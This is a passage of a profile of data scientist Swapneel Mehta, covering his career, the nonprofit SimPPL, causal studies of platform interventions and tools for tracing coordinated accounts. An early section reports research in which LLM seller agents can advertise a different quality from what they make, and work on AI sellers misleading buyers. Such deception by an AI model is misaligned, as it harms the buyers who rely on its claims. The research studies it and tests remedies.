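# Swapneel Mehta on multi-agent security, misinformation and AI governance

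## Mehta's career and research questions

Swapneel Mehta is a data scientist who studies deception on social networks such as Twitter and Reddit and, in his later work, in online marketplaces. He investigates how misleading claims spread on these platforms and whether the platforms' countermeasures work. Mehta earned a doctorate in data science at New York University (NYU) in 2023 and then did postdoctoral research at Boston University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He also co-founded SimPPL, a nonprofit that trains students and builds software that journalists use to trace online manipulation. His early studies concern people and the accounts they run, and since about 2024 he has also studied AI agents that advertise and trade.

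### Four basic terms

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the motive of the person who spreads it. Someone who forwards a wrong polling date to a family group chat, believing it is right, spreads misinformation. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. A political operative who made up that date to keep the other side's voters at home was spreading disinformation. The difference is intent, which outsiders can seldom observe directly.

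A platform intervention is a step a platform takes to change what users see or do. Mehta's doctoral research included a study of one such intervention, Twitter's warning labels on some of Donald Trump's tweets.

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. An LLM agent is an LLM set up to take actions towards a goal. Mehta is a joint first author of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a simulated market in which OpenAI's GPT-4o plays every buyer and seller. In each round, a seller agent chooses what quality of goods to make and, separately, what quality to advertise. Economists often also require that an agent work for someone. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines AI agents as autonomous software that pursues goals on behalf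 of a human principal. The agents in the simulated market have no principal and instead maximise a profit or a benefit, as the researchers told them to. The results are therefore direct evidence of how a model behaves once it has a goal, but only indirect evidence of how an assistant would behave when shopping for a real customer.

### From Mumbai to Boston

Mehta studied computer engineering at D.J. Sanghvi College of Engineering, part of the University of Mumbai, and graduated in June 2018. As an undergraduate he interned at Smokescreen, a cybersecurity company, where he worked on software that generates plausible names for decoy machines. In 2017 he co-founded a student group, DJ Unicode, to teach open-source programming to other undergraduates. Its research branch was a forerunner of the training SimPPL runs today.

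Mehta's first full research post was at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from March 2018 to July 2019. He built graph neural networks, models that learn from objects and the links between them, to reconstruct the paths of particles after a collision. He also maintained DeepJet, a machine-learning package that ran at 42 sites around the world, according to his CV. The work gave him more than a year of practice with very large datasets before he began his doctorate in 2019, though none of it concerned social media.

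During his doctorate, Mehta interned at Adobe's research arm from May to December 2020, working on a system that recommends trending hashtags for videos. In February 2021 he joined NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, which studies how social media affect political life. NYU Center for Data Science's profile *Swapneel Mehta* lists his supervisors as Richard Bonneau, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker, and his interests as causality and "simulation-based inference", which means using a simulated process to work out the hidden causes of real data.

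Much of the research behind Mehta's thesis, *Towards Informed Interventions to Limit the Effects of Misleading Information on Social Networks*, concerned causal effects, meaning the difference between what happened after an intervention and what would have happened without it. One study was about Twitter's labels on Trump's tweets, and another was about the news people shared during Reddit outages. Between August 2021 and June 2022, Mehta was also a visiting researcher with the Torr Vision Group at Oxford, where he simulated the effect of manipulative accounts on Reddit's recommendations.

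In the summer of 2022, Mehta spent three months as an intern on Twitter's Civic Integrity team, which dealt with misinformation about elections and other civic matters. He worked to raise the precision of a classifier that scored more than a million tweets a week for likely civic or health misinformation. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that were in fact misinformation. Mehta (2023) reports a 20% improvement in a curriculum vitae from December 2023, but he reports 30% in the web version of the same document. Both figures are his own, and the lower one is safer to cite. His posts at Twitter, Adobe and Slack were all internships, though short biographies tend to list the companies as former employers without mentioning this.

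Mehta finished his doctorate in August 2023 and in October began a joint postdoctoral position at Boston University's Questrom School of Business and MIT's Sloan School of Management. His colleagues at NYU had been mostly political scientists and statisticians. At the business schools, his work shifted to what the Policy Center for the New South, in its 2024 profile *Swapneel Mehta*, called "behavioral economics research into platform governance". By 2026 he was describing himself first as executive director of SimPPL and then as a postdoctoral affiliate of the two universities.

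Alongside his academic affiliation, Mehta is a member of the Integrity Institute, a think tank whose members are current and former platform staff, researchers and policy specialists. He joined in March 2023, co-wrote some of its guidance on platform transparency and elections that year, and later sat on its community advisory board. According to the news list on his personal site, he joined the governing board on 15 April 2026, and the institute's *About Us* page confirms that he is on the board.

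### SimPPL

SimPPL (pronounced "sim people") began as a program to simulate a social network, and Mehta was using the name by September 2021. In *Simulating Social Networks*, he described a plan to combine several kinds of data into one model of how information and beliefs move across platforms such as Facebook and Twitter, fit that model to real records, and then test interventions on it. Late in 2021, he presented the early work to research groups at both companies.

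In 2021 the NYC Media Lab, which brings universities and media companies together, chose SimPPL for a programme on AI and local news. The programme led to a pilot with VTDigger, a news organisation in Vermont. News sites know a good deal about their visitors but very little about people who don't visit. Mehta explains in *Journalism + AI* that SimPPL's tool used signals from social networks to estimate what those people cared about. This was market research for publishers, which is different from controlling misinformation. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics still describes SimPPL this way in its profile *Swapneel Mehta*, but the description is out of date. In 2022 SimPPL worked with *The Sunday Times* and the German publisher Ippen on Parrot Report, which tracked how articles from Russian state-backed media spread on Twitter. Its successor, Arbiter, opened to a first group of users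 in October 2025.

Another project, Sakhi, supplies families with expert-checked information on maternal and reproductive health over WhatsApp. Mehta co-founded it and led the team that ran its field experiments, which reached more than 400 families in India and Bangladesh.

Students have done much of the building at SimPPL. In November 2023 SimPPL (2023) invited undergraduates to apply for a "Responsible AI" fellowship with support from Google Research. Fellows would first attend training workshops, then join small teams, under academic or industry mentors, to produce research tools and publications. In late 2025 SimPPL reported on its home page, *Rebuilding Trust in Online Information*, that it had trained more than 150 fellows. That number is weak evidence of what they learned. There is better evidence in *Updates*, where Mungra reports that many of the engineers who built Arbiter had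 started as fellows and interns, and in Mehta's publication list, where several papers have students as first authors. Those papers are joint work, and the students deserve the primary credit for them.

Mehta lists small early grants of 7,500 dollars from the NYC Media Lab in 2021 and 10,000 dollars from the Wikimedia Foundation in 2023. Mehta gives a total of 180,000 dollars by December 2023, from funders that also included Google, Amazon's cloud business, Mozilla and the Goethe-Institut. The Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network have since joined the main funders. Mehta now puts the sum raised at 2.5 million dollars "alongside our collaborators", so the figure includes money that partners won and cannot be treated as SimPPL's own income. Google, which is among the funders, also owns YouTube, one of the platforms whose content Arbiter traces.

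Mehta's curriculum vitae lists 25,000 dollars from Mozilla's Responsible Computing Challenge. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *The Responsible Computing Challenge Announces First Awardees in India* (2024), a grant of that size went to D.J. Sanghvi College, Mehta's old college, for a SimPPL research programme aimed at undergraduates from underserved communities. The United States Agency for International Development supplied the funds, and Mozilla ran the scheme.

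On a personal site in April 2024, Mehta still called SimPPL a "research collective" and named two foundations that gave it material support. SimPPL is now a nonprofit with tax-exempt status in the United States.

Mehta has been described as both the founder and a co-founder of the organisation, sometimes within the same year. Mehta used "founder" in the 2023 curriculum vitae and wrote "I founded and co-lead" as late as 2025. The Policy Center for the New South used "co-founder" in 2024, and the same term appears in the Integrity Institute's description and Mehta's own 2026 biography. The other founder is Dhara Mungra, a data scientist whom Mehta met at NYU's Center for Data Science. Fast Forward, which supports technology nonprofits, credits the two of them together in *Meet the 2026 Accelerator Cohort* (2026).

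Mungra's own accounts explain the discrepancy. Mungra wrote *About me* while working at the data company Bombora, and described being "a member of SimPPL, a student-run research collective". Mungra later left Bombora to join full-time as co-founder and head of product, and by September 2025 claimed four years of work at SimPPL. So Mehta started the simulator and is one of two co-founders of the nonprofit that exists today.

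### How the research agenda changed

Around 2023, Mehta's research agenda for limiting disinformation on social networks had three parts. The first was to estimate the causal effects of policy interventions. The second was to audit content recommendation algorithms, which choose what appears in a user's feed. The third was to build "civic integrity tools", software that helps journalists and officials spot manipulation of public debate.

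By late 2025, Mehta had changed the statement to refer to "reducing strategic deception in information environments where humans interact with AI agents". In 2026, Mehta changed the opening phrase to "AI-mediated information exchange" and added the engineering of AI systems that trace digital harms. In the newer agenda, AI is thus both a possible source of deception in the research and a tool for investigators in SimPPL's products.

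The shift was gradual. In December 2023, Mehta helped organise a workshop on multi-agent security, the study of threats that arise when AI agents, people and institutions interact. The April 2024 biography already mentioned "modeling online marketplaces" above the older three-part list, and talks titled "Market Interventions for Safer Agentic AI" followed in December 2024. The clearest product of the new direction is a conference paper by Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, on AI sellers that mislead human buyers.

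The kind of remedy also changed. A warning label requires the platform to judge a particular post. In the marketplace work, Mehta and his co-authors instead use a truth warrant, in which the seller puts money in escrow behind a claim and loses it if a challenge shows the claim to be false. Buyers who have received the goods have a reason to report a lie, so the platform does not have to look for lies itself. This suits a shop better than a political argument, because a buyer can check a product against its advertisement, while few political claims can be tested as clearly. The marketplace studies therefore do not fully answer the questions of 2023.

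Mehta did not drop those questions. In 2026 he still listed the study of Trump's tweets as a working paper among his selected publications, along with a newer one on what users do after blocking. Audits of recommendation algorithms have faded most and no longer appear as a separate line of research, though SimPPL still promises to show people "what shapes your social feed".

The main constant in Mehta's research is how he poses questions. He takes a setting in which some participants can mislead others, changes one rule or finds a case where a platform changed it, and compares the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. For Twitter's labels, the comparison had to come from historical data. In the simulated market, Lei and colleagues could run the comparison directly, with the same goods, prices and budgets, once with warrants and once without.

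Mehta has also continued to use simulation. He intended the 2021 simulator to fit records from real networks. In the 2026 simulated market, the researchers set the prices, costs and penalties themselves, so they can compare rules cleanly but can't tell how large the effect would be on a real platform.

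## Simulation and causal inference as tests of platform policy

A platform that labels misleading posts needs to know whether the labels slow their spread. Comparing labelled posts with unlabelled ones can give the wrong answer, because the platform chose which posts to label. If moderators focus on posts that are already popular, labelled posts can spread further than the rest even when the labels work.

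For example, suppose 100 misleading posts appear in a week, 20 of them from popular accounts, and a label cuts the sharing of any post by a fifth.

| Invented example | Posts | Posts labelled | Shares per post without a label | Shares per post with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular accounts | 20 | 16 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Ordinary accounts | 80 | 4 | 100 | 80 |

The 20 labelled posts average 656 shares but would have averaged 820 without labels, so the causal effect of labelling is a loss of 164 shares per post. The unlabelled posts average 145 shares, so a manager who compared the two groups' averages would wrongly conclude that labels more than quadruple sharing.

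Popularity is a confounder here because it affects both which posts get a label and how far they spread. An analyst who can measure popularity can compare similarly popular posts and find the correct drop of 20%. But real posts also differ in ways nobody has recorded, such as how angry a claim makes its readers. A platform could avoid the problem by choosing at random which posts to label. Outside researchers cannot order such an experiment, and a platform may not want to leave known falsehoods unlabelled in an election week.

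The problem arises with real labels too. Zannettou (2021), in *I Won the Election!*, found that tweets with warning labels had more engagement than tweets without them. The labels may have backfired, or Twitter may have labelled tweets that were going to get more engagement anyway.

Mehta has used two methods to supply the missing comparison. In simulation, a researcher builds an artificial network and can switch a policy on and off. In causal inference from observed data, the researcher searches a real network's records for a credible comparison for the treated posts.

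### Probabilistic programs and the SimPPL simulator

A probabilistic program is computer code that makes some of its choices at random and that a researcher can also use to reason backwards, from results to causes. A program for a social network might draw a number for each user's interest in politics, then treat that number as the chance that the user comments on a political post. Run forwards, it produces an invented record of comments. To reason backwards, the researcher supplies a real record and asks which levels of interest would probably have produced it. The calculation follows Bayes' theorem:

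p(hidden values | data) ∝ p(data | hidden values) × p(hidden values)

The last term, the prior, is what the researcher believed before seeing the data. The term before it measures how likely the program is to reproduce the real record under a given guess. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, which gives a probability for each plausible value. RecSim NG, a framework for simulating recommendation systems (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2020), uses the same principle. Researchers describe how users behave and learn the model's parameters from data.

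Mehta planned the SimPPL simulator along these lines. According to his site *Mehtaverse*, its early title was "Simulating Social Network Interventions with Probabilistic Programs", and PPL is the usual abbreviation for a probabilistic programming language. In 2021, he and Noah Kasmanoff had also used the technique to model COVID-19 infections and the policies meant to control them.

After fitting such a program to real records, a researcher can test a policy by editing part of the code, such as the ranking rule. The researcher leaves the fitted users unchanged, runs the program many more times and compares the outcomes. The same simulated users appear under both rules, so differences between users can't confound the comparison.

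### Coordinated activity and Reddit's ranking rules

Mehta and co-authors from NYU and Oxford put part of this plan into practice in *Estimating the Impact of Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Content Recommendations* (Mehta, State and colleagues, 2022), presenting early results at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is Facebook's term for accounts acting together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing. Mehta and colleagues estimate how much misleading content such accounts can push into other people's feeds under different ranking rules, but do not try to detect the accounts in real data.

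Reddit suited the purpose because its posts were public and the company had explained how its feeds sorted them. The researchers collected 2.7 million posts from r/politics, a large forum on American politics, and 23 million comments on them. They then gathered 5.1 million posts and comments that the 5,000 most active users had made across the site. These covered nearly 32,000 communities, too many to simulate, so the researchers used a classifier to sort them into 26 categories. The classifier's first choice was right slightly less than half the time, which makes it a weak basis for modelling users' interests. The reported analysis uses 2,500 of these 5,000 users.

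Each simulated user has a set of interests, a level of activity, a susceptibility to influence and a tendency to comment or vote. At each step an ordinary user browses the feed and then votes, comments, posts or does nothing. Coordinated users target chosen communities according to an agenda. All users' activity affects the ranking, which determines what everyone sees next. The researchers ran the simulation with and without the coordinated users and used the difference between the runs to measure the damage.

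They compared five of Reddit's ranking rules, using a single rule for all users in any one run:

- "New" favours the most recent posts.
- "Top" favours posts with many upvotes from a fixed period.
- "Rising" favours recent posts with many comments and upvotes.
- "Controversial" favours posts with many upvotes and many downvotes.
- "Best" favours posts that fit the user's past engagement.

For attacks of roughly the same size, "controversial" led to many more views of disinformation over time, while "rising" almost eliminated them. The paper plots these results as curves but does not quantify the difference. "Controversial" plausibly had this effect because it counts downvotes in a post's favour, so users who object to a post help to promote it. The success of "rising" is harder to explain, since coordinated accounts can also supply comments and upvotes, and the paper offers no explanation.

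The results also cover only brigading, in which members of one community vote down content in another to bury it. Mehta and colleagues describe a second tactic, closer to what people usually mean by a disinformation campaign, in which puppet accounts repeat the same narrative until it looks popular, but they report no results for it.

Mehta is not an author of *Detecting and Quantifying Malicious Activity with Simulation-based Inference* (Gambardella, State and colleagues, 2021), which is easy to mistake for his work because it covers a similar subject and shares three authors with the 2022 paper. Gambardella and colleagues simulated people rating films, with a few malicious users trying to boost a chosen title, and then inferred from the ratings which users were malicious. When the attackers made no effort to hide, 100,000 runs of the program identified them almost exactly. When one attacker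 disguised the ratings, the program gave an 85% probability that there was no attacker. They also cancelled the malicious users' ratings to measure the damage, and found that attackers did more harm when they aimed at the same film.

They did this in what they call a "toy" model. The 2022 paper uses a more realistic network but runs the program only forwards, with priors set from past Reddit activity. It leaves conditioning the simulation on real records for later. The published results therefore fall short of the fitted simulator Mehta had planned.

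### What a simulation can establish

The main objection to simulation is that its results depend on its assumptions. In the 2022 paper, users never leave a community or switch to a different feed. If real users do either when a forum is attacked, the advantage of "rising" might shrink or vanish. Mehta and colleagues reply that priors based on real data leave less room for arbitrary choices. That helps, but data on ordinary activity are weak evidence of how people would behave during an attack.

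A better reply is that the study compares five rules, so an error that affects them all equally does not change their ranking. A researcher can vary each doubtful assumption to see whether the ranking holds. The paper's repeated runs do not check this, because they measure chance variation under one set of assumptions. The paper also does not compare its output with a real attack. Its ranking is a hypothesis that Reddit could have tested, but it is too weak a basis for choosing a feed.

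More recent simulations often use an LLM to simulate each user. The LLM is given a post and a description of a person, and predicts what that person would do. Lei and colleagues' simulated market works this way. In *MOSAIC*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) built a social network of such agents and compared them with 204 people, each matched with an agent given the same personal profile. The agents liked and commented about as often as the people, but shared slightly less. Earlier research had found that false news spreads faster than true news among humans, but it did not in the simulated network.

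The choice of language model can also determine whether a policy appears to work. In Liu and colleagues' counts, when GPT-4o played the users, false posts drew about 3.4% of all reactions, both without moderation and under a scheme combining an automated fact-checker with notes from users. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played them, the same scheme cut the share from 3.3% to less than 0.1%. A language model thus adds its own assumptions to a simulation, and these are harder to inspect than assumptions written in code. How they affect the results is still an open question in late 2026. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) examines whether changing the agents' circumstances measurably changes how they collaborate. If it doesn't, testing a new policy on them is of little use.

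### Twitter's interventions on Trump's tweets

Mehta's main study of real interventions concerns Donald Trump's tweets around the 2020 presidential election. It extends *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* (Sanderson et al., 2021), which followed the tweets from 1 November 2020 until Twitter suspended the account on 8 January 2021. Twitter put a warning label on some tweets and went further on others, stopping users from retweeting, replying to or liking them. Comparing Trump's tweets only with each other removed any differences between the tweets' authors.

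When Twitter blocked a tweet, it usually did so within an hour, and retweets then stopped. Tweets it labelled spread further and for longer than those it neither labelled nor blocked. On Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, the messages blocked on Twitter appeared more often than any others. On Reddit, they also appeared in communities with more than five times as many followers as those where the other messages appeared.

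Sanderson and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Twitter's actions caused these differences or whether Twitter had acted on the messages most likely to spread. The blocked tweets had gained retweets faster than the others in their first hour, which suggests the second explanation, at least for those tweets.

The working paper "Identifying the Causal Effects of Twitter's Interventions on Trump's Tweets", by Mehta, James Bisbee, Zeve Sanderson, Richard Bonneau, Joshua Tucker and Jonathan Nagler, tries to separate the two explanations. Stanford's *2022 TSRC Agenda* (2022) lists a talk by Mehta on the study. In his online summary, *Causal Inference*, Mehta writes that the study examines warning labels and tweet removal across all four platforms, using "synthetic counterfactuals" to estimate the average effect. The summary does not specify which posts make up the comparison group, and neither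 it nor Mehta's short descriptions of the doctoral thesis include the estimates.

A synthetic counterfactual is usually a weighted average of untreated cases that behaved like the treated one before the intervention. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tweet gained 500 retweets a minute before Twitter labelled it, while one unlabelled tweet gained 400 and another gained 600. Weighting the two unlabelled tweets equally gives 500, which matches the labelled tweet. If their average later falls to 300 a minute and the labelled tweet falls to 240, the label is estimated to have cut retweeting by 60 a minute.

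This works only if the mix of comparison tweets would have kept matching the labeled tweet had Twitter done nothing. That assumption fails when the tweet's subject is suddenly in the news. The label must also not affect the comparison tweets, which is doubtful when they come from the same account and reach the same followers. Twitter often acted quickly and did not publish the exact time of each label, so there is little data for matching that certainly predates the label.

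Mehta says on his personal site that his doctoral research was among the first to show platforms that interventions can have meaningful effects elsewhere "even if they seem ineffective within their platform". The 2021 figures do not show an intervention that fits this description. Labels seemed ineffective on Twitter, but labelled messages appeared on Facebook and Instagram about as often as messages that Twitter had left alone. Blocked messages spread more widely elsewhere, but blocking did work on Twitter. His claim therefore depends on the working paper's estimates. A more modest claim is well supported, that a platform looking only at its own data can miss most of what happens to a message it has blocked.

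Any estimate from observed data may be biased by an unmeasured confounder. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that most research on social media's effects on society has not yet produced causal estimates that researchers agree on. The best response is to test the method on cases where the true effect is known to be zero. For example, a researcher can pretend that Twitter labelled a tweet it left alone, then run the same calculation. If the effects estimated for these pretend labels are as large as the estimated effect of the real ones, the original estimate cannot be trusted. Mehta's summary does not mention such a test.

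### Outages and blocking

Another way to reduce confounding is to find a change that nobody aimed at particular posts. Mehta did this in a working paper with Kevin Aslett, Bonneau, Tucker and Nagler on Reddit's outages, which interrupt the feedback that users get from one another. The title listed in Mehta's 2023 curriculum vitae gives the finding but not the size of the increase: "Platform Outages Increase the Sharing of High-quality News on Reddit". A technical fault does not single out misleading posts as a moderator does, so the design is stronger in this respect than a comparison of labelled and unlabelled tweets. But a site may fail because a major story has drawn too many visitors, and the story would also change what people share.

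Mehta has also studied blocking, an intervention by users themselves. He lists "Estimating the Effects of Blocking on User Behavior", with Dhvani Shah and Shristi Shetty as first authors, as a working paper and a 2025 conference poster, without results. An earlier public study, *How Decentralization Affects User Agency on Social Platforms* (Surve, Shamraj and Mehta, 2024), makes no causal estimate. The researchers collected a month of blocks on Bluesky, whose open design lets outsiders download them. They classed the top 1% of blockers each day as "anomalous" and suggested that blocking by users could help to identify problematic behaviour. But a cut-off at the top 1% will produce a group of outliers however people behave. To estimate the effects of blocking, the researchers would have to compare users who blocked someone with similar users who did not, and follow both groups afterwards.

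## Tracing coordinated campaigns and the case for open platform data

In the Reddit simulation, Mehta and his co-authors knew which accounts were working together because they had created them. On a real platform, an investigator has to find such accounts and then show that they are misleading people. SimPPL's tools for journalists, Parrot Report and Arbiter, help mainly with finding the accounts.

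### What counts as coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes networks of accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour and publishes reports about them. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to accounts that work together to mislead people, but only when fake accounts are central to the effort and its aim is to manipulate public debate. Meta's investigators judge accounts by how they behave, regardless of what they post.

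The posts may therefore be true, or simply opinions. In early 2024 Meta removed 104 Facebook accounts from a Croatian network that praised the governing party, HDZ, and linked the network to people in the party's youth organisation. The operators deceived readers by inventing the people who gave the praise, including a supposed environmentalist, though praise for a party is not misinformation. Conversely, someone who shares a false rumour under their own name spreads misinformation without inauthentic behaviour.

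Honest campaigns can be just as coordinated as deceptive ones. A charity that asks its members to post the same slogan at noon misleads nobody if the members are real and the request is public.

Not everyone uses the term in Meta's sense. Grégoire (2021), in *The Impact Assessment*, written for the research group EU DisinfoLab, complained that the term had never been clearly defined and that its meaning varied between platforms. Mehta, in a set of slides titled *Role of News and Media in the fight against Disinformation*, describes networks of accounts "promoting disinformation", which makes content part of the definition again. Investigators using Meta's definition don't have to decide what is true, but outsiders find it hard to apply because they seldom know who runs an account.

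### How investigators find accounts that act together

Outsiders start from what they can see. Mehta's slides recommend looking for accounts that share the same links and hashtags within short intervals. In practice this takes five steps:

1. Collect posts on a subject, with the author and time of each.
2. For each link or hashtag, find pairs of accounts that shared it within a set interval, such as five seconds.
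3. Draw a network in which a line joins each matching pair, and drop the pairs with few matches.
4. Look for dense groups, where most accounts have a line to most of the others.
5. Read the posts and profiles in those groups.

The result depends on how many matches chance would produce. Suppose two strangers each post the same 1,000 articles. If each posts at a random moment of the day, they can expect about 0.13 matches within five seconds, so even two would be surprising. But if both follow the outlet closely and post at a random moment in the ten minutes after publication, they can expect about 18. To interpret the count, an investigator needs to know how quickly people usually share the outlet's articles.

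Shared behaviour does not prove deception. Fans who agree to post a hashtag when an album comes out will form a dense group of accounts posting within seconds of one another. India's 2019 general election is a harder case. *Trend Alert* (2021) documents how organisers used WhatsApp groups of Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) supporters to arrange mass posting on Twitter. According to the study, the operation was centrally controlled but voluntary, and it probably produced hundreds of nationwide trends.

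If those supporters posted from their own accounts, the campaign falls outside Meta's definition. Other users may still have been misled, because scripted posts looked like a spontaneous surge of opinion. Meta has a lesser category, inauthentic behaviour, for people who inflate the reach of content while making little effort to hide who they are. The Indian campaign is close to the boundary of that category, and counting simultaneous posts cannot show whether it falls inside.

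*Characterizing Political Campaigning with Lexical Mutants on Indian Social Media* (2024) covers amplification campaigns during the farmers' protests and the dispute over India's citizenship law. BJP accounts spread 38% of these campaigns and opposition accounts spread 40%. A tool that treated every such campaign as deceptive would flag both sides for activity that much of the public would consider ordinary politics.

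A dense group is therefore a lead, and an investigator needs evidence of deception, such as stolen profile photos, false biographies or a hidden common operator, before making an accusation. Platforms are much better placed to find the operator. Meta, for example, could see that a network in Bangladesh had paid for its advertisements mostly in the local currency.

### Parrot Report and Russian state-backed media

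Parrot began in June 2022 as a project of four journalists and engineers from *The Times*, *The Sunday Times* and Ippen, on a fellowship run by JournalismAI at the London School of Economics. They wanted an early warning system for manipulated narratives from state-backed media. They used software to sort more than 25,000 Russian media articles that mentioned Ukraine into 194 topics, as they recount in JournalismAI's *tracing echoes our journey to the center of manipulated narratives* (2022). A second program marked passages of propagandistic language, and they scored each topic by the number of marks.

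The team then had to decide by hand which topics were narratives, and admitted that calling a narrative "manipulated" involves many value judgements. It had also struggled to get academic access to Twitter's data. SimPPL joined as a partner to study how the articles spread on Twitter.

Jhagrut Lalwani did that analysis at SimPPL between October 2022 and May 2023, and thanks Mehta for support. Lalwani's *Unraveling Coordinated Behaviour* examines how articles spread, not whether they are true. Lalwani chose this approach to avoid relying on lists of reliable and unreliable outlets, which invite the objection "who fact-checks the fact-checkers".

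The tweets in the dataset contained about 7,030 different links. Nearly all led to the state-backed outlets RT and Sputnik, and 69 led to the Russian foreign ministry. Lalwani first looked for accounts that had repeatedly shared the same link in the same second, then widened the interval to five seconds and required more than ten matches.

One pair of accounts shared the same article in the same second 42 times, and within five seconds of each other 71 times. Neither account belonged to the outlets. Chance is unlikely to explain this. If both accounts had posted at random moments in the ten minutes after publication, they would have needed to share about 25,000 of the same articles to produce 42 exact matches, more than three times the number of links in the dataset. The accounts may have had a common operator, but two unconnected people who had each set up software to post every new RT or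 Sputnik headline would produce much the same pattern.

The next pair had 10 exact matches, and 55 within five seconds. One account in the pair belonged to a state-backed outlet and had about 356,000 followers. Lalwani accepts that somebody will naturally repost an outlet's article within seconds, but points to 17 cases in which another account tweeted the link first and a state-backed outlet followed within five seconds. An article usually appears on a website before the outlet tweets it, which could explain this order. In the examples Lalwani gives, the two tweets have almost identical wording, as they would if both accounts had copied the headline automatically.

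He also found surges of matching posts around major events, such as President Biden's warning to Vladimir Putin in December 2021. These surges are weak evidence of a campaign, because news outlets publish more on such days and their followers share more. Many groups included accounts that no longer existed, but Lalwani could not tell whether their owners or Twitter had closed them.

The analysis most needed a comparison. The same calculation for the BBC or Reuters would have shown whether 42 exact matches is unusual for a busy news outlet. Lalwani had planned to add other outlets, but Twitter first limited and then ended academic access to its data. He notes that the outlets he studied may not have been behind the activity themselves. Parrot Report found accounts that acted in step, but it did not show that the Russian state directed them.

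Mehta also co-wrote *Bridging Nodes and Narrative Flows* (2024), a later study of disinformation on Telegram that looks for influential channels instead of simultaneous posts. It scores each channel by how many channels point to it, how well connected those channels are, and how closely its neighbours are linked to one another. The score identified 14 channels that carried misinformation between communities, 12 of them public. Removing those 12 from the network increased the number of separate communities by a third. The same channels promoted several Russian campaigns, including ones about the war in Ukraine and the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall.

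That makes the channels sensible places to intervene, but deleting points from a map of links doesn't account for operators replacing them, as they often do. Franklin and colleagues describe how Doppelganger, a Russian operation against support for Ukraine, kept returning to Meta's platforms despite daily removals since 2022.

### Arbiter and EditBetter

Arbiter, Parrot's successor, covers more platforms and also examines what the posts claim. According to Wikimedia Enterprise, the branch of the Wikimedia Foundation that supplies Wikipedia's data to large users, Arbiter divides thousands of posts on a subject, such as a dispute over a new data centre, into narrower narratives and shows which accounts are driving each one. It then extracts the claims those accounts make and selects the ones worth checking.

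To check a claim, Arbiter picks keywords and searches a stored copy of the English Wikipedia. When it finds relevant articles, it fetches their latest versions, compares the claim with them, and gives the user a summary with links to the sources the articles cite. Mungra released an early version of the claims feature to test users in 2026.

EditBetter sends information the other way, from social media to Wikipedia. It shows volunteers editing an article what people on social media are claiming about the subject, along with ratings of source reliability and related articles. An editor of the page on the drug semaglutide, for example, can see which misconceptions are circulating and address them. Mehta presents the benefit as a hypothesis, and the first test is whether editors who see these claims bring a draft closer to a "gold-standard" article.

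Wikipedia is useful as a reference because it is free, it covers a huge range of subjects, and a reader who doubts the result can follow the citations. But it is a poor standard for contested claims, where editors may still be arguing over the wording, and for new claims that no article covers yet. Fetching the latest version helps with breaking news but also exposes Arbiter to edits made a minute earlier.

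Language is a more serious problem. Mehta had earlier said that Arbiter could work across languages and countries without local knowledge because it focused on sharing behaviour, regardless of content. Checking claims against the English Wikipedia gives up that advantage. A rumour about a district election in Bangladesh may have no English article, and a missing article doesn't show whether the rumour is true.

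Using the two tools together also risks circularity. If EditBetter prompts volunteers to write about a popular claim, Arbiter may later check the claim against text written because of that claim. Wikipedia's requirement for outside sources limits this risk if editors enforce it.

Mehta reports that the content SimPPL collects for Arbiter draws more than 100 billion views a month and spans over 15 languages. Wikimedia Enterprise puts the number of platforms at nine, and SimPPL gives a monthly reach of more than two billion people. The view and reach figures measure the audience of the posts, not of Arbiter, which has far fewer users. SimPPL counts more than 75 journalists, with work in eight countries, and Mehta also lists UN agencies, a national press agency and a national regulator as users.

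### Claims about enforcement and accuracy

In a profile of Mehta, DW Akademie, the media development arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, credits SimPPL's joint investigations with "informing platform enforcement by Meta and X" but does not name a case. On its home page, SimPPL connects a feature in the news outlet *Rest of World* to Meta's removal of a Bangladeshi network in 2024.

Meta did remove 50 accounts and 98 pages, which about 3.4 million accounts followed, and found links to people associated with the ruling Awami League. Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024) also covered the removal. But Franklin and colleagues attribute the discovery to Meta's own investigation, which grew out of an earlier removal of spam in the region. They credit no outside group for it, though in the same document they credit Gong, a Croatian campaign group, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic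 Research Lab for leads on other networks. When Meta removed a smaller pro-government network in Bangladesh in 2018, Gleicher, in *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Bangladesh* (2018), also thanked an outside group, the analysis company Graphika, for a tip.

The only *Rest of World* feature in Mehta's list of news, dated 1 May 2024, is about Sakhi, the health service. SimPPL's account may still be right, because a company can act on a tip without saying so, but the public record supports at most a sequence of events. There is even less evidence for X, since the results on SimPPL's home page include no action by X. The other example there is a set of AI-generated videos about Burkina Faso that SimPPL says it flagged before YouTube labelled them, which again shows only the order of events.

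Arbiter's accuracy matters because its users may publish accusations based on its findings. Neither Wikimedia Enterprise nor SimPPL's home page gives an error rate for the tool. Even a good detector can mislead when deceptive accounts are rare. Suppose 100 accounts in 10,000 are deceptive, and a tool catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 99 honest accounts, more than half of all the accounts it flags. A fair test would measure how well Arbiter distinguishes networks that platforms have already exposed from fan clubs, activists and party volunteers. The claim checker needs a separate test against human fact-checkers in several languages.

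### Access to platform data

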